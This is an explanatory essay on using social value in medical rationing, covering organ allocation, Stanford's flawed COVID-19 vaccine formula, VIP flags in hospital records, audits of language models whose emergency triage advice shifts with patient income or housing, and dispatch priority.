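Johnson (2019), in *What should be the role of social value in organ allocation decisions?*, argues that the Seattle committee discredited a reasonable idea by carrying it out badly. His proposal covers organs from dead donors in Britain. Doctors would still consider medical suitability, urgency and prognosis first. When patients are equal on these, the organ now goes to whoever has waited longest, but Johnson would give it to whoever is most valuable to society. Anyone medically suitable could still join the waiting list.

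Removing waiting time is no great loss, since Persad and colleagues point out that queues favor well-informed and well-connected people. But that is equally an argument for a lottery. Johnson answers the charge that he treats patients as mere means by saying that somebody goes without treatment under any system and that the recipient remains free to live as he likes. Mogensen also rejects the charge, because using a person's usefulness as a reason isn't the same as treating him like an object.

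Johnson considers using social value only to break ties in waiting time, but rejects this because such ties would hardly ever occur. Instead, he counts patients as equally urgent if they will all die before another organ is likely to arrive. British hospitals transplanted roughly one heart every two days, so everyone expected to die within two days of the last transplant would be in the same group. Social worth would then decide who lives whenever two people in the group matched the same heart.

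Johnson concedes that this could lead to a death. A valued patient who could have waited might get today's heart, and another might arrive tomorrow, too late for the patient who couldn't wait. He answers that the supply is steady enough to predict. The average may be steady, but if hearts arrive independently at that rate, the chance of at least one arriving in the next 24 hours is about 39%, and the chance of one that matches the patient is lower. That is a large risk to take for an estimate of somebody's social value.

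### Two patients and a formula

Johnson wants experts to choose the patients, with help from an algorithm. A formula would at least apply the same standard to everybody, which the Seattle committee didn't do. Suppose two patients are equally suitable for one available dialysis machine. Ruth is a widowed cannery worker with four children and no savings. Alan is an engineer with a degree, one child, substantial savings and a seat on his church council. An administrator scores them out of ten on factors the committee used.

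| Factor | Ruth | Alan |
|---|---|---|
| Dependants | 8 | 2 |
| Family's financial need | 9 | 2 |
| Occupation and future potential | 3 | 8 |
| Education | 2 | 9 |
| Church and community activity | 2 | 8 |

To avoid favoritism, the administrator weights all five factors equally, and Alan wins by 29 points to 24. A colleague then sensibly suggests averaging education and occupation into one factor, because they measure much the same thing. The four remaining factors still have equal weights, but Ruth now wins by 21.5 to 20.5, even though nothing about either patient has changed.

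The reason is that Ruth leads by an average of 6.5 points on the two family factors, and Alan leads by an average of 6 on the others. If w is the share of the total weight given to the family factors, Ruth wins when 6.5w is greater than 6(1 − w), or when w is above 0.48. Five equal factors make w 0.40, and four make it 0.50. Equal weights can therefore still favor one patient, because the result depends on how many factors someone chose to include. The same is true of a proposal in the Los Angeles Times' *Whose Life Should We Save When Technology Is Scarce?* to weigh medical and non-medical factors equally and then hold a lottery among the top scorers.

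The scores also depend on choices. Net worth was on the Seattle list, with no indication of whether more of it counted for or against a patient. If the administrator treats savings as evidence of prudence and gives Ruth 1 and Alan 9, Alan wins the four-factor version by 27.5 to 13.5. Ruth's 2 for community activity may mean only that she has four children and a job. A hospital that used such a formula could at least calculate where the result flips and then ask what reason it has for preferring 0.40 to 0.50, though it's hard to think of one that Ruth should accept.

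## Health workers first: pandemic rationing and Stanford's vaccine algorithm

In a pandemic, some of the people who need a scarce treatment are also the people who provide it. A hospital can give them priority without guessing at each person's overall worth to society, as the Seattle committee had to. It needs to know only that its wards will run short if too many nurses fall ill. This is the strongest case for priority by role, and many governments acted on it when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce. But the case depends on knowing who does which work, and in December 2020 Stanford's hospital used a scoring formula that got this badly wrong.

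### Two reasons to put a nurse first

Persad and colleagues defend instrumental value against the charge that it ranks people. They argue that a hospital that treats essential staff first does so for the sake of the patients they will help, not because it values the staff more in themselves. A role can therefore earn priority in one shortage and none in another. Funeral directors might be essential to public health in an influenza pandemic, but giving them intensive-care beds would not relieve a shortage of beds. The principle also predates dialysis, since in the 1940s an expert committee gave penicillin to American soldiers before civilians, partly on the basis of how quickly a soldier could return to duty.

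Persad and colleagues accept instrumental value only in some public health emergencies, and they are stricter still about reciprocity. They think reciprocity could cover nurses whose employers required them to care for contagious patients, especially if the nurses didn't volunteer. They think it fits laboratory staff who make vaccine less well, because those workers run no serious risk and others could replace them. Replaceability seems misplaced as a test of reciprocity. Whether colleagues can cover a nurse's shifts matters a great deal to her future usefulness, but if she caught the virus at work, her hospital owes her the same whether or not someone else could have worked the shift.

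Emanuel and Persad (2023), in *The shared ethical framework to allocate scarce medical resources*, reviewed the guidance that governments and expert bodies wrote for COVID-19. They found five values behind it: maximising benefit and preventing harm, mitigating disadvantage, equal moral concern, reciprocity and instrumental value. Reciprocity has generally served as a tiebreaker between otherwise similar recipients, and the World Health Organization gave it "narrower scope and more limited importance" than other principles. Instrumental value had much more influence, yet many documents relied on it without naming it. This omission matters because a government that hasn't explained why health workers come first will struggle to specify which of them qualify.

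### Who came first

On 1 December 2020 the committee that advises the US government on vaccines recommended offering the first doses to health care personnel and residents of long-term care homes (Dooling, Marin and colleagues, 2020, *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices' Updated Interim Recommendation for Allocation*). Emanuel and Persad's comparison of guidance shows that other countries set different priorities.

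| Country | First group | Place of health workers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Health workers and long-term care residents | First |
| Australia | Quarantine and border workers, priority groups of front-line health workers, and staff and residents of aged and disability care | First, but only some of them |
| United Kingdom | Residents of care homes for older adults, and their carers | Second, with people aged 80 and over |
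| Norway | People at risk of severe illness and death | Second |

These orders can all be reasonable, because a hospital with plenty of healthy staff gains less by protecting them. The breadth of some groups is harder to defend. Massachusetts put every health care worker in its top group, so administrators, laboratory researchers and graduate students who had nothing to do with COVID-19 or patients got vaccine before nursing-home residents did. In *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols*, Parker, Persad and Peek (2022) argue that the priority the national committee recommended for health workers was also too broad and violated the committee's own principles.

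Surveys give only limited support for ranking patients by who they are. Pinho and Araújo (2021), in *How to fairly allocate scarce medical resources?*, gave 254 Portuguese doctors and nurses hypothetical choices between two patients and tested ten criteria, including merit and parenthood. The respondents judged waiting time and pain to be the fairest criteria, neither of which depends on a patient's place in society. Ethicists often disagree with them about waiting time, and Persad and colleagues reject queues outright. But merit is different from usefulness in an emergency, so someone who objects to rewarding contributions to society, as most respondents did in the survey Mogensen cites, could still want nurses vaccinated first.

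### What a nurse's return is worth

Suppose a nurse and another patient both need the last ventilator, and either will die without it. If the nurse recovers, the number of extra lives she can be expected to save is

m = r(1 − s)L

where r is the chance that she returns before the surge ends, s is the share of her work that colleagues can absorb, and L is the number of lives that work saves. If the nurse has a chance p of surviving on the ventilator, treating her saves p(1 + m) lives on average. Treating the other patient saves q, his own chance of surviving. The nurse should come first, if only lives count, when p(1 + m) is greater than q.

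The following numbers are illustrative. A nurse sick enough to need a ventilator will probably not be back at work within weeks, so let r be 0.1. Suppose her work would save two lives, but colleagues can absorb 80% of it. Then m = 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04. If she has a 50% chance of survival, she scores 0.5 × 1.04 = 0.52, so she outranks only patients whose own chance is below 52%. Few doctors could tell 50% from 52% at a bedside, so on these figures her job would do little more than break ties.

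The result depends heavily on the inputs. If so many staff are ill that colleagues can cover only 20% of her work, m rises to 0.16 and she outranks patients with up to a 58% chance of survival. If she were also 90% likely to return in time, m would be 1.44, and she would outrank even a patient who was certain to survive. A hospital that let staff choose these numbers themselves could justify almost any priority.

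The case for putting the nurse first is much stronger with vaccines, even with the first set of figures. Suppose a dose has a 10% chance of preventing an illness that would keep her off work during the surge. With s and L unchanged, the dose saves 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04 other lives, the same as before. But the other candidate for the dose is now a healthy person who will probably live either way. Suppose getting the dose now rather than from a later delivery cuts the risk of death by 0.001 for the nurse and by 0.01 for an 80-year-old man. The dose then saves 0.041 lives if she gets it and 0.01 if he does. She would still come first if the dose had only a 3% chance of keeping her at work.

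In the ventilator case, the nurse's usefulness added 0.02 to a direct benefit of half a life. With the vaccine, her usefulness is four times the older man's whole benefit. Whoever is passed over for a vaccine can also usually get a dose later, while someone who needs a ventilator can't wait. But this calculation favors only staff whose absence would lead to deaths. For an administrator of the nurse's age who works from home, L is roughly zero, and the dose would do ten times as much good for the man of 80.

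### Should medicine count only medical benefit?

All these calculations count the lives a nurse will save as a reason to treat her, and some philosophers think a hospital shouldn't take those lives into account. Dan Brock, in *Separate spheres and indirect benefits* (2003), distinguishes two versions of the objection. According to the "separate spheres" view, each social activity has its own purpose. Punishment should go only to lawbreakers, for example, and medical care should be given according to medical need and benefit. This excludes gains outside health, such as an employer's savings when a worker recovers. The objection to indirect benefits excludes gains that reach other people through the patient, even medical gains. Brock's example is a surgeon who will save five other patients if she gets a scarce medicine.

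The separate-spheres objection does not defeat the case for giving the nurse priority, because her work produces health. Anyone who would give priority to employed people because their recovery helps the economy has to answer both objections.

Frances Kamm, the critic of Taurek who wrote about the sore throat, thinks it is unfair to prefer the surgeon, but she allows one kind of usefulness to count. Suppose A, B and C all need a drug, and B is a fast runner who can carry a share of it to C. Kamm thinks a rescuer may give it to B for that reason, because C needs the drug itself. If B were a doctor who would save C by operating, C would need B rather than the drug, and preferring B would be unfair to A. By this test, a nurse who gives injections resembles the runner if protecting her gets vaccine to other people, while an intensive-care nurse resembles the surgeon. That difference seems too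 small to decide which nurse gets priority.

du Toit and Millum (2016), in *Are Indirect Benefits Relevant to Health Care Allocation Decisions?*, attack the idea behind the test, which is that a resource should serve the purpose for which someone designed it. A company might have developed the cancer drug cetuximab to shrink tumours, to save lives or to make money, and the choice of description decides which benefits count. They also answer Kamm's argument that the patient who loses out is treated merely as a means, since he loses only because he is no use to others. A sweatshop owner who gives his workers a break solely to raise output does treat them that way. A hospital that counts each patient's own survival, and then the survival of others, does not. This reply seems right.

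Brock's objection from fairness is harder to dismiss. He applies Broome's account of claims to the surgeon and concludes that everyone who needs the medicine should get a fair chance of it, even though treating her would save other patients. Du Toit and Millum imagine that C and D need the same drug and that D has a sick child, E, who will die without D's care. A hospital that ignores indirect benefits gives E's life no weight. They then change the case so that D and E each need half a dose, which makes both benefits direct but leaves C's complaint, if he has one, unchanged.

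That comparison shows that C's complaint doesn't depend on indirectness. C may still have a complaint, and Brock thinks he has one in both cases, because Brock doesn't accept that fairness always favours the larger number. The remaining dispute is the one between Taurek and his critics. Anyone who would save two people over one without a lottery has no good reason to choose differently when one of the two would be saved by the other's work.

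Brock calls the fairness objection strong but "not fully decisive". He thinks it is weakest when legislators divide public money and strongest when a doctor chooses between her own patients, who need to trust that she cares only about their medical needs. He was writing about benefits outside health, but the point about trust also applies to giving a nurse priority for a ventilator. It applies much less to a vaccine schedule that a health ministry publishes in advance.

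He also had the practical worry that once officials start to count indirect benefits, they have no obvious place to stop, their estimates get less reliable, and prejudice can enter, as when people undervalue work done in the home. Persad and du Toit, in *The Case for Valuing Non-Health and Indirect Benefits*, reply that a convenient measure is no help if it measures the wrong thing. Polling a classroom is far easier than polling a nation, but the result reveals little about what the nation's people want. Stanford's formula ran into both problems, since it relied on facts that were easy to find in personnel records but were a poor guide to who was treating COVID-19 patients.

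### How Stanford's formula left out its residents

Stanford Medicine had 5,000 doses for its first round of vaccinations. Vaccinating all of its roughly 1,300 residents, the doctors in training who rank lowest among a hospital's physicians, would have taken 26% of those doses. Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reported that seven residents were on the list. That same week, the hospital had asked residents to volunteer for intensive care because it expected a surge.

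The formula gave each employee a score between 0 and 3.48, and higher scores went first, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). It added up points of three kinds. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* (2020) lists them:

- **Age:** points for employees aged 65 and over or 25 and under.
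- **Job and department:** points for the prevalence of COVID-19, the percentage positive for it, and the percentage of coronavirus tests collected.
- **State guidance:** points based on guidelines from the California Department of Public Health.

Residents got fewer points for age. They also had no assigned "location" to enter because they rotate between units, and they told Palo Alto Online (*Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations*, 2020) that they received zero points for it. A missing location therefore had the same effect as a safe one. This account comes from an email in which a chief resident passed on what Stanford's leaders had said, and Michigan Public (2020) noted that the hospital had not explained the algorithm when NPR asked.

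Senior staff did better under the algorithm. *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) describes how a 68-year-old chief clinician could score well on age and normal duties while seeing all his patients by video. In the Los Angeles Times' *Stanford 'neglecting its front-line workers' in COVID-19 vaccine rollout, doctors say* (2020), a resident complained that doses went to people who had been "working from their couches".

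According to the AI Incident Database, a public record of failures involving automated systems, the formula allegedly favoured "superiority of position". None of the published inputs measured rank directly, but senior doctors tend to be older and to belong to a fixed department, so age and location could act as proxies for rank without anyone intending it. A spokeswoman said that three of the top leaders had not had the vaccine and would wait until everyone else at Stanford Medicine who wanted it had been offered it, which is some evidence against the view that leaders were simply helping themselves.

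Tim Morrison, who directed the ambulatory care team, told protesters that "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work", in a video described in BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020). That was a poor explanation, because the program followed rules that people had written, not rules it had learned from data. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in medical algorithms, told the San Francisco Chronicle that nobody should hide behind an error in an algorithm "when they literally designed the algorithm".

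Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, gave a better account. He said that a formula weighted towards severe illness would rank younger workers lower, while one weighted towards direct care of COVID-19 patients would rank other people lower. This is true, but a formula meant to prevent deaths still has to account for exposure, because an employee's risk of dying is the chance of infection multiplied by the chance of death once infected. That risk is small for anybody who meets almost no one. Stanford added points instead of multiplying risks, so a high score for age could offset the low exposure of working from home. Neither of Sehgal's aims quite captures instrumental value, and the formula had no input for how many patients would suffer if a particular doctor fell ill.

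Mary Leonard, who chaired the pediatrics department, wrote that most residents and fellows were within the first 10,000 places. The delivery contained only 5,000 doses, and almost all the residents ranked too low to get one. The flaw might have gone unnoticed if there had been 10,000. Andrew Beam, an AI researcher at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that the hospital could have found the problem by asking staff to enter their details in a trial run. The residents' council said that leaders knew of the error on Tuesday, three days before the vaccinations began. Sehgal declined to comment on that, but said people had mistaken draft lists, meant for review, for final ones.

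Residents and fellows protested on Friday, 18 December, and that evening the hospital gave out doses to whoever queued. One resident waited 90 minutes and called it a "free-for-all". By Monday night more than 600 residents and fellows had received the vaccine. The hospital dropped the formula, asked departments to choose who should go first, and adopted a plan that gave more weight to where people worked. Division chiefs and other leaders also decided that faculty on the original list would wait until all front-line trainees had received the vaccine.

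The University of California's hospital in San Francisco had started with where people worked, putting everyone in COVID-19 units and emergency rooms, including cleaners, in the same priority group. At least one surgical fellow got her early appointment by lottery. Just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated were nurses and residents. This policy also gave priority by role, but it didn't depend on anyone's standing in the hospital.

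### When a role earns priority

Priority should depend on a person's specific task, so working for a hospital isn't enough. Sharif Vakili, one of the Stanford residents who protested, said that an eye doctor in an outpatient clinic was at no greater risk than a supermarket cashier. Persad and colleagues similarly question whether an influenza pandemic makes it necessary to save every legislator. A legislature may need enough members to pass emergency laws, but that supports protecting only some of them, and only if such laws are needed.

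Workers should get priority only if they can do the work while the emergency lasts, so a nurse has a stronger claim to a vaccine than to a ventilator. The priority should also end when the shortage does. Emanuel and Persad suspect that some American eligibility rules helped make lying about eligibility seem normal by staying in place after the vaccine shortage ended.

High rank is a poor guide to how hard someone is to replace. Persad and du Toit point out that many chief executives are productive but inessential, because someone else could take over with little lasting loss. A respiratory therapist on a short-staffed ward may be much harder to replace.

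Any rule that rewards a role gives people a reason to claim it falsely. Student deferments from military service encouraged abuse, and during the pandemic people lied about their age, address and illnesses to get vaccine. But overly strict checks can waste vaccine, as when providers in New York threw doses away because they couldn't find enough patients who met the rules. Emanuel and Persad suggest reserving a share of doses for each of several groups at once, for example half for front-line health workers and a quarter each for two others, so that doses don't sit unused while one group is checked. A hospital can verify its own staff more easily than a state can verify strangers, but it needs this week's rota, not just job titles, to know who is working on the COVID-19 ward.

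## Emergency rooms: VIP flags in records and models that react to income

Stanford's formula favoured senior doctors without anyone intending it. In emergency rooms, staff sometimes favour important patients on purpose, and language models can treat rich and poor patients differently without being instructed to.

### Marked records at NYU Langone

On 22 December 2022 The New York Times reported that electronic patient records at NYU Langone Health, a nonprofit hospital system in New York, noted whether patients had donated to the hospital or had ties to its executives. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York hospital posted VIP status in patient EHRs* reports that doctors frustrated by the favouritism had sent the newspaper screenshots, and that eleven said they had resigned from the emergency department because of it. Lipp (2023) describes Room 20, which the hospital set up for both patients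 in danger of dying and VIPs. Hot Air's *RHIP in the ER* (2022) recounts that trustees had their own phone number to call.

The hospital denied that any of this changed anyone's care. Fritz François, its chief of operations, said the records sometimes listed patients as friends or family of employees, including guards and housekeepers, so that colleagues could pay them courtesy visits. These patients "don't skip the triage process, don't jump any lines", he said. The hospital's lawyer attributed the accusations to resentment over hiring and promotion. But dozens of doctors and other emergency staff told the Times that the hospital's denial was untrue for many VIPs.

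Everyone seems to agree that the notes existed, but not on what staff did because of them. Courtesy visits could plausibly explain a note that a patient is a housekeeper's brother, but not why a doctor needs to know about a donation. The resignations are also some evidence, since people rarely leave a job over a harmless label. Comparing waiting times for flagged and unflagged patients at the same triage level would settle the question better than testimony from either side.

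The practice extends beyond one hospital. The physician Robert Pedowitz told Capital & Main that major donors at the University of California, Los Angeles, had "preferred access to specialists with long waiting lists" and to MRI scans. Heilman (2017) writes in *Priority access to care in the Emergency Department*, a paper from Oregon Health and Science University, that VIPs, friends of physicians, and emergency staff and their families often go ahead of other people in the lobby, who may be critically ill. Heilman also warns that the practice angers employees and lowers morale, which fits the resignations in New York.

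### What status does to care

The best measurements come from American military hospitals, which record the rank of both patient and doctor. Schwab and Singh (2023), in *How Power Shapes Behavior*, studied 1.5 million emergency visits in which the queue largely determined which doctor a patient saw. Among patients of the same rank, those who outranked their doctor did better. A captain, for example, did better with a lieutenant than with a major, and the captain's own health or habits can't easily explain the difference.

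Doctors put 3.6% more effort into patients who outranked them, and those patients were 15% less likely to need a hospital admission in the next 30 days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What military doctors can teach us about power in the United States* (2024). As a result, the same doctors put 1.9% less effort into lower-ranked patients, whose risk of returning to the emergency room or needing admission rose by 3.4%. If everyone started with the same risk, the harm to four or five junior patients would cancel the benefit to one senior patient. This comparison is rough because the two outcomes aren't quite the same, but emergency doctors usually see more than five patients in a shift.

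The advantage, which no flag or policy prompted, was larger when emergency rooms were busiest, when losing a doctor's attention does other patients the most harm. It lasted for up to five years after a patient retired. A retired colonel can't give a doctor orders, so the doctors were probably responding to status rather than fear of what the patient might do.

Special treatment can also harm the person who gets it. Diekema (2000), in *It's wrong to treat VIPs better than other patients*, imagines a hospital's chief of staff arriving with abdominal pain. The doctor may want to spare him a rectal examination that any other patient would have, and so miss what it would have shown. *The care of VIPs in the emergency department* lists other risks, including excessive tests, treatment and consultations, admitting VIPs who could go home, and sending home VIPs who should stay.

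Doctors call this pattern "VIP syndrome", but *The recommended patient syndrome* ends by calling for research into how common it is. The military results suggest that a modest amount of extra attention helps. But a senior officer still goes through the ordinary process, whereas a celebrity or a trustee with the chief executive on the phone disrupts it. More attention also isn't always better medicine, since the extra resources Schwab and Singh counted included more opioids.

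### Privacy, donations and courtesy

A famous patient may need privacy or protection that others don't. Anthony MacIntyre, an emergency physician at George Washington University Hospital, said in Relias Media's *Beware of inconsistent care when treating VIPs* that his department mostly changes access and security for VIPs but tries to keep their medical care the same. Moving a celebrity out of a crowded emergency room may also make it calmer for everyone. JournalFeed's *VIPs in the ED*, which summarises the article on excessive tests, accepts this as a reason to move a VIP when other things are equal, but says a VIP should never get a bed before a sicker patient.

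The privacy defence covers different people from those on the New York list. A film star may need a private room, and so may a woman whose violent husband is looking for her, but a trustee whom nobody recognises doesn't. Privacy also doesn't justify using a room meant for dying patients if one of them needs it. A note reading "private room, restricted visitors" would give staff all the information they need without mentioning money.

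The argument from donations resembles Godwin's argument for saving Fénelon. Gifts pay for buildings and equipment that treat thousands of people, so giving a donor an hour's priority may be worth it. NYU Langone's *Our Story*, for example, credits philanthropy with enabling every step of a rebuilding plan that included a new children's hospital. But the argument holds only if donors would give less when made to wait like everyone else. Hospitals can thank donors by putting their names on buildings, which doesn't delay anyone's treatment. And if a gift does buy faster care, it is a payment, and the hospital should be able to publish the price.

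Tax law makes this defence more awkward. A nonprofit hospital must benefit a broad enough class of people and serve a public interest to keep its exemption (Washington Square News, *NYU Langone accused of withholding tax break funds*, 2024). The university's spokesman pointed to more than $70 million in charity care and about 75 family health centres. These benefit the public, but they don't show that the hospital needs to favour donors in its emergency room to provide them.

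Courtesy to staff families is easier to justify, because it can cover the housekeeper's mother as well as the surgeon's. Nobody else loses much if a colleague drops by with a cup of tea. Moving the mother up the queue is harder to justify. She won't return to work on the ward, so instrumental value doesn't apply, and any reciprocity is owed to her daughter, the employee. A hospital could promise faster care for family as a job benefit, but the patients who would wait longer didn't agree to that.

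### What American law requires

The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 (EMTALA) applies to hospitals that take part in Medicare, which include nearly all American hospitals with an emergency department. The hospital must give an appropriate medical screening examination to anyone who comes and asks for one, regardless of their ability to pay. If the examination reveals an emergency, the hospital must stabilise the patient or arrange a proper transfer. It may ask about insurance, but it can't delay the examination or treatment to do so.

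EMTALA doesn't set the order in which patients are seen or forbid extra attention to a donor. Courts have generally taken "appropriate" screening to mean the screening the hospital normally gives patients with similar symptoms. On that reading, a hospital breaks the law if it skips part of the standard examination because a patient is uninsured, but it can give a trustee an additional scan unless doing so leaves someone else with less than the standard. A hospital that let software recommend less screening for poor patients could therefore have a legal problem even if nobody intended the difference.

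### Nine models and a thousand emergency cases

Researchers can measure this kind of difference more cleanly in a language model than in a doctor, because they can give a model the same case repeatedly and change only the patient's background. A team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai did this in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that the team gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and no further tests more often for low-income patients.

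*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version with 500 cases and 23 descriptions, breaks the effects down by decision. The researchers tested GPT-4o and eight open models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and Microsoft. Each model judged whether the case was urgent, how much testing the patient needed, where to treat the patient and whether to recommend a mental health assessment. The researchers compared these decisions with those for the same patient without any social description.

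| Decision | Effect of income | Effect of having no housing |
|---|---|---|
| Triage urgency | None significant across the models combined | Score 3.0% higher in Gemma-2-9B |
| Tests and imaging | High income: score 7.4% higher in Qwen-2-72B and 3.5% higher in Qwen-2-7B. Low income: lower across the models combined | None significant across the models combined |
| Level of treatment | Middle income: score 4.3% lower in Phi-3.5-mini | Score 13.6% higher in Phi-3.5-mini and 7.7% higher in Qwen-2-7B |
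| Mental health assessment | None significant across the models combined | 41% increase overall, and 73.3% in GPT-4o |

Income therefore mattered mainly for testing, and housing mainly for mental health and admission. The triage effects were small. Across all nine models, describing a patient as unhoused raised the urgency score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or fewer than two extra urgent classifications per hundred patients. An effect of that size might still matter in a system that sorts millions of people, but it is much smaller than the mental health effect.

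These figures alone don't show whether rich patients got too many scans or poor patients too few. An unnecessary scan costs money and can lead to more unnecessary procedures. But the medical facts were identical, so at least one of the two recommendations must have depended on something else. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported the differences in the final study.

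Omar and colleagues also challenged GPT-4o on 40 cases in which it had recommended a mental health assessment only after learning the patient's social group. In 30 of them, it cited the group as a reason. It changed its recommendation in 24 of the 40 when challenged. A doctor reading such an explanation could object, but software that sorts patients automatically would usually have acted before anyone objected.

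### Do newer models do better?

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test on GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, with 500 cases and 32 descriptions. GPT-5 varied its decisions at least as much as GPT-4o, and it recommended mental health screening for some LGBTQIA+ groups in every case. It also assigned several marginalised groups higher urgency but less advanced testing, so it's too simple to describe the model as biased either for or against them.

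Three models from 2026 sent poorer patients to the emergency room more often. Wong, whose ZIP-code results appeared earlier, also tested patients who stated their circumstances. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent 23% of patients who said they lived in a nicer postcode and 73% of those who said they lived in public housing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 63% of patients with private insurance and 100% of those without insurance. GPT-5.4-mini ranged only from 87% to 100%, and its lowest figure was for an uninsured patient with two jobs, which doesn't fit a simple preference for the poor. Gemini rated the danger at about 8 out of 10 in every condition, so it changed where the patient should go without changing its rating of the illness.

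A one-sentence instruction to ignore occupation, insurance and address eliminated Claude's gap in this test and cut Gemini's from 50 points to 17 and GPT's from 13 to 7. Each condition had only 30 runs. These are also cheaper models, of the sort companies might use for large volumes of triage, so the flagship models could behave differently.

Instructions worked less well in a test of open models on children's emergency cases. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) told every model to disregard insurance, income and housing, then added one such fact at a time to 352 real cases. With a high-income neighbourhood added, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B lowered the urgency in 14.5% of cases and raised it in 1.7%. With a low-income neighbourhood, it lowered the urgency in 3.1% and raised it in 8.5%. Homeless children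 were also more likely than securely housed ones to have their urgency raised.

Larger models weren't more consistent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer in 41% of all comparisons, against 16% for the much smaller Qwen model. Further training on triage cases reduced Qwen's rate to 5%. The retrained model still raised the urgency in every case when the researchers added that the child was having a seizure, so the training hadn't simply made it unresponsive to new information. These totals exaggerate the social bias, however, because they include reactions to any added text. Even a note that the family spoke English changed Qwen's answer in 19% of cases before the further training. The difference between results for rich and poor descriptions is better evidence of social bias than the total number of changes.

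*Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) found that sex and race made no significant difference to the urgency ratings of Gemini 2.0 Flash or OpenAI's o3-mini, though they did affect several other models. The study didn't test income, and the later Gemini model's response to ZIP codes suggests that a good result on race may not carry over to income. In China, *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that income and insurance were among the main sources of bias in three domestic models, and that Qwen recommended transferring uninsured patients more often.

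Most audits find some bias, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) observes, but they measure different things and usually test commercial models whose exact version outsiders can't identify. A hospital can't rely on a published result for a model with the same name, or assume that the next release will have fixed the problem. It has to test the version it plans to use on the decisions that version will be used for.

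### When a social fact matters medically

Some social facts should affect care. Telling a homeless man to go home and rest in bed is useless, and a cook with an infectious stomach illness needs to stay away from work. Aljohani and colleagues separate facts that may carry information about the illness, such as an ambulance crew's warning or a recent hospital stay, from insurance, income and housing, which shouldn't change urgency unless they change the clinical picture.

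A patient's social circumstances can be relevant to one decision and irrelevant to another. Homelessness may be a good reason to keep a patient in hospital overnight, because he has nowhere safe to recover, but it doesn't make his fever more dangerous than another man's. Poverty may be a reason to offer help with the cost of medicine, but not to skip a scan that he needs and a richer patient would get. In one of Omar and colleagues' cases, a patient had vomiting and diarrhoea, and most of the models added a mental health assessment when he was described as unhoused. Homeless people do have higher rates of depression, but two physicians saw no clinical reason for the assessment in this case.

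Wong considers the best argument for sending poorer patients to the emergency room, that they may not be able to get an appointment anywhere else. A doctor might reasonably decide the same thing after asking the patient, but a model that relies on a ZIP code uses an assumption the patient can't correct because she doesn't know about it. In Wong's test, the headache and blurred vision called for urgent assessment whoever the patient was. A sign of wealth made care worse, because Gemini sent only 58% to 72% of patients from the rich ZIP codes to the emergency room, and good access to a family doctor can't justify that.

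### How a VIP flag could reach a model

A hospital's record system can show a note such as "trustee, friend of the chief executive" to everyone who opens a patient's file. If the hospital adds an AI assistant that reads the whole file, the note may become part of the language model's input, along with the patient's blood pressure and list of medicines. A language model can respond to anything in its input, so the note can influence a recommendation unless somebody removes it or the model has learned to disregard it.

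The NYU Langone notes and models' reactions to income in test cases are both documented. It is an inference that a model in a working hospital has favoured a patient because of a VIP flag, and none of these experiments tested such a flag. Other work makes the inference plausible. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) found that nine leading models recommended less intensive care when a patient's notes contained stigmatising language. Models also respond to text that doesn't belong in a medical record. Shryock's *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (2026) reports that a clearly labelled advertisement raised the share of answers choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6% across 12 models.

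The direction of the effect is much harder to predict. A model might order more scans for a trustee, as several did for high-income patients, or send him to his own doctor instead of the emergency room, as Gemini did with people from nice postcodes. A hospital could test this cheaply by running old cases through the model with the flag, without it, and with a neutral note of the same length, then comparing the urgency, tests and admissions it recommends. The neutral note is needed because any extra text can change some answers.

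An obvious precaution is to delete the VIP flag before the model reads the file. Security staff could still see it on a separate screen. But doctors' written notes can also reveal a patient's status. Deleting every VIP field would not remove a note that begins "pleasant 70-year-old, whose family paid for the new wing".

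## Emergency dispatch: Denver's dignitaries rule and priority telephone service

Emergency dispatchers have to rank people based on little more than a phone call, before anyone has examined the patient or seen the crime scene. Knowing who is calling can therefore easily change how serious the call sounds. In 2014, Denver withdrew a rule that drew police supervisors' attention to calls from politicians, days after a newspaper reported it. A federal scheme that helps many of the same politicians get a mobile phone connection ahead of everyone else dates from 2000 and is still running.

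### How dispatchers rank calls

Denver's call takers question the caller and send what they learn by computer to police, fire or paramedic dispatchers, who relay it to the crews, according to the City and County of Denver's *Denver 9-1-1*. Many American centres rank police calls with the Police Priority Dispatch System, which Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simplify to five levels in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*. Staff can handle OMEGA calls by phone without sending an officer. ALPHA is for routine follow-up, and BRAVO is for past crimes and possible dangers that nobody has witnessed. DELTA, which accounts for 46% of calls, is for violence that is happening or has just happened. ECHO, which accounts for fewer than one call in 10,000, is for immediate dangers that need specialists.

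The level depends on the incident, and the definitions do not include the caller's identity. Medical dispatch works similarly. Aurora, next to Denver, began matching its response to the severity of each medical call in 2023, when less serious incidents made up nearly a quarter of the total, according to Aurora Fire Rescue's *AFR Launches Priority Dispatch Approach* (2023).

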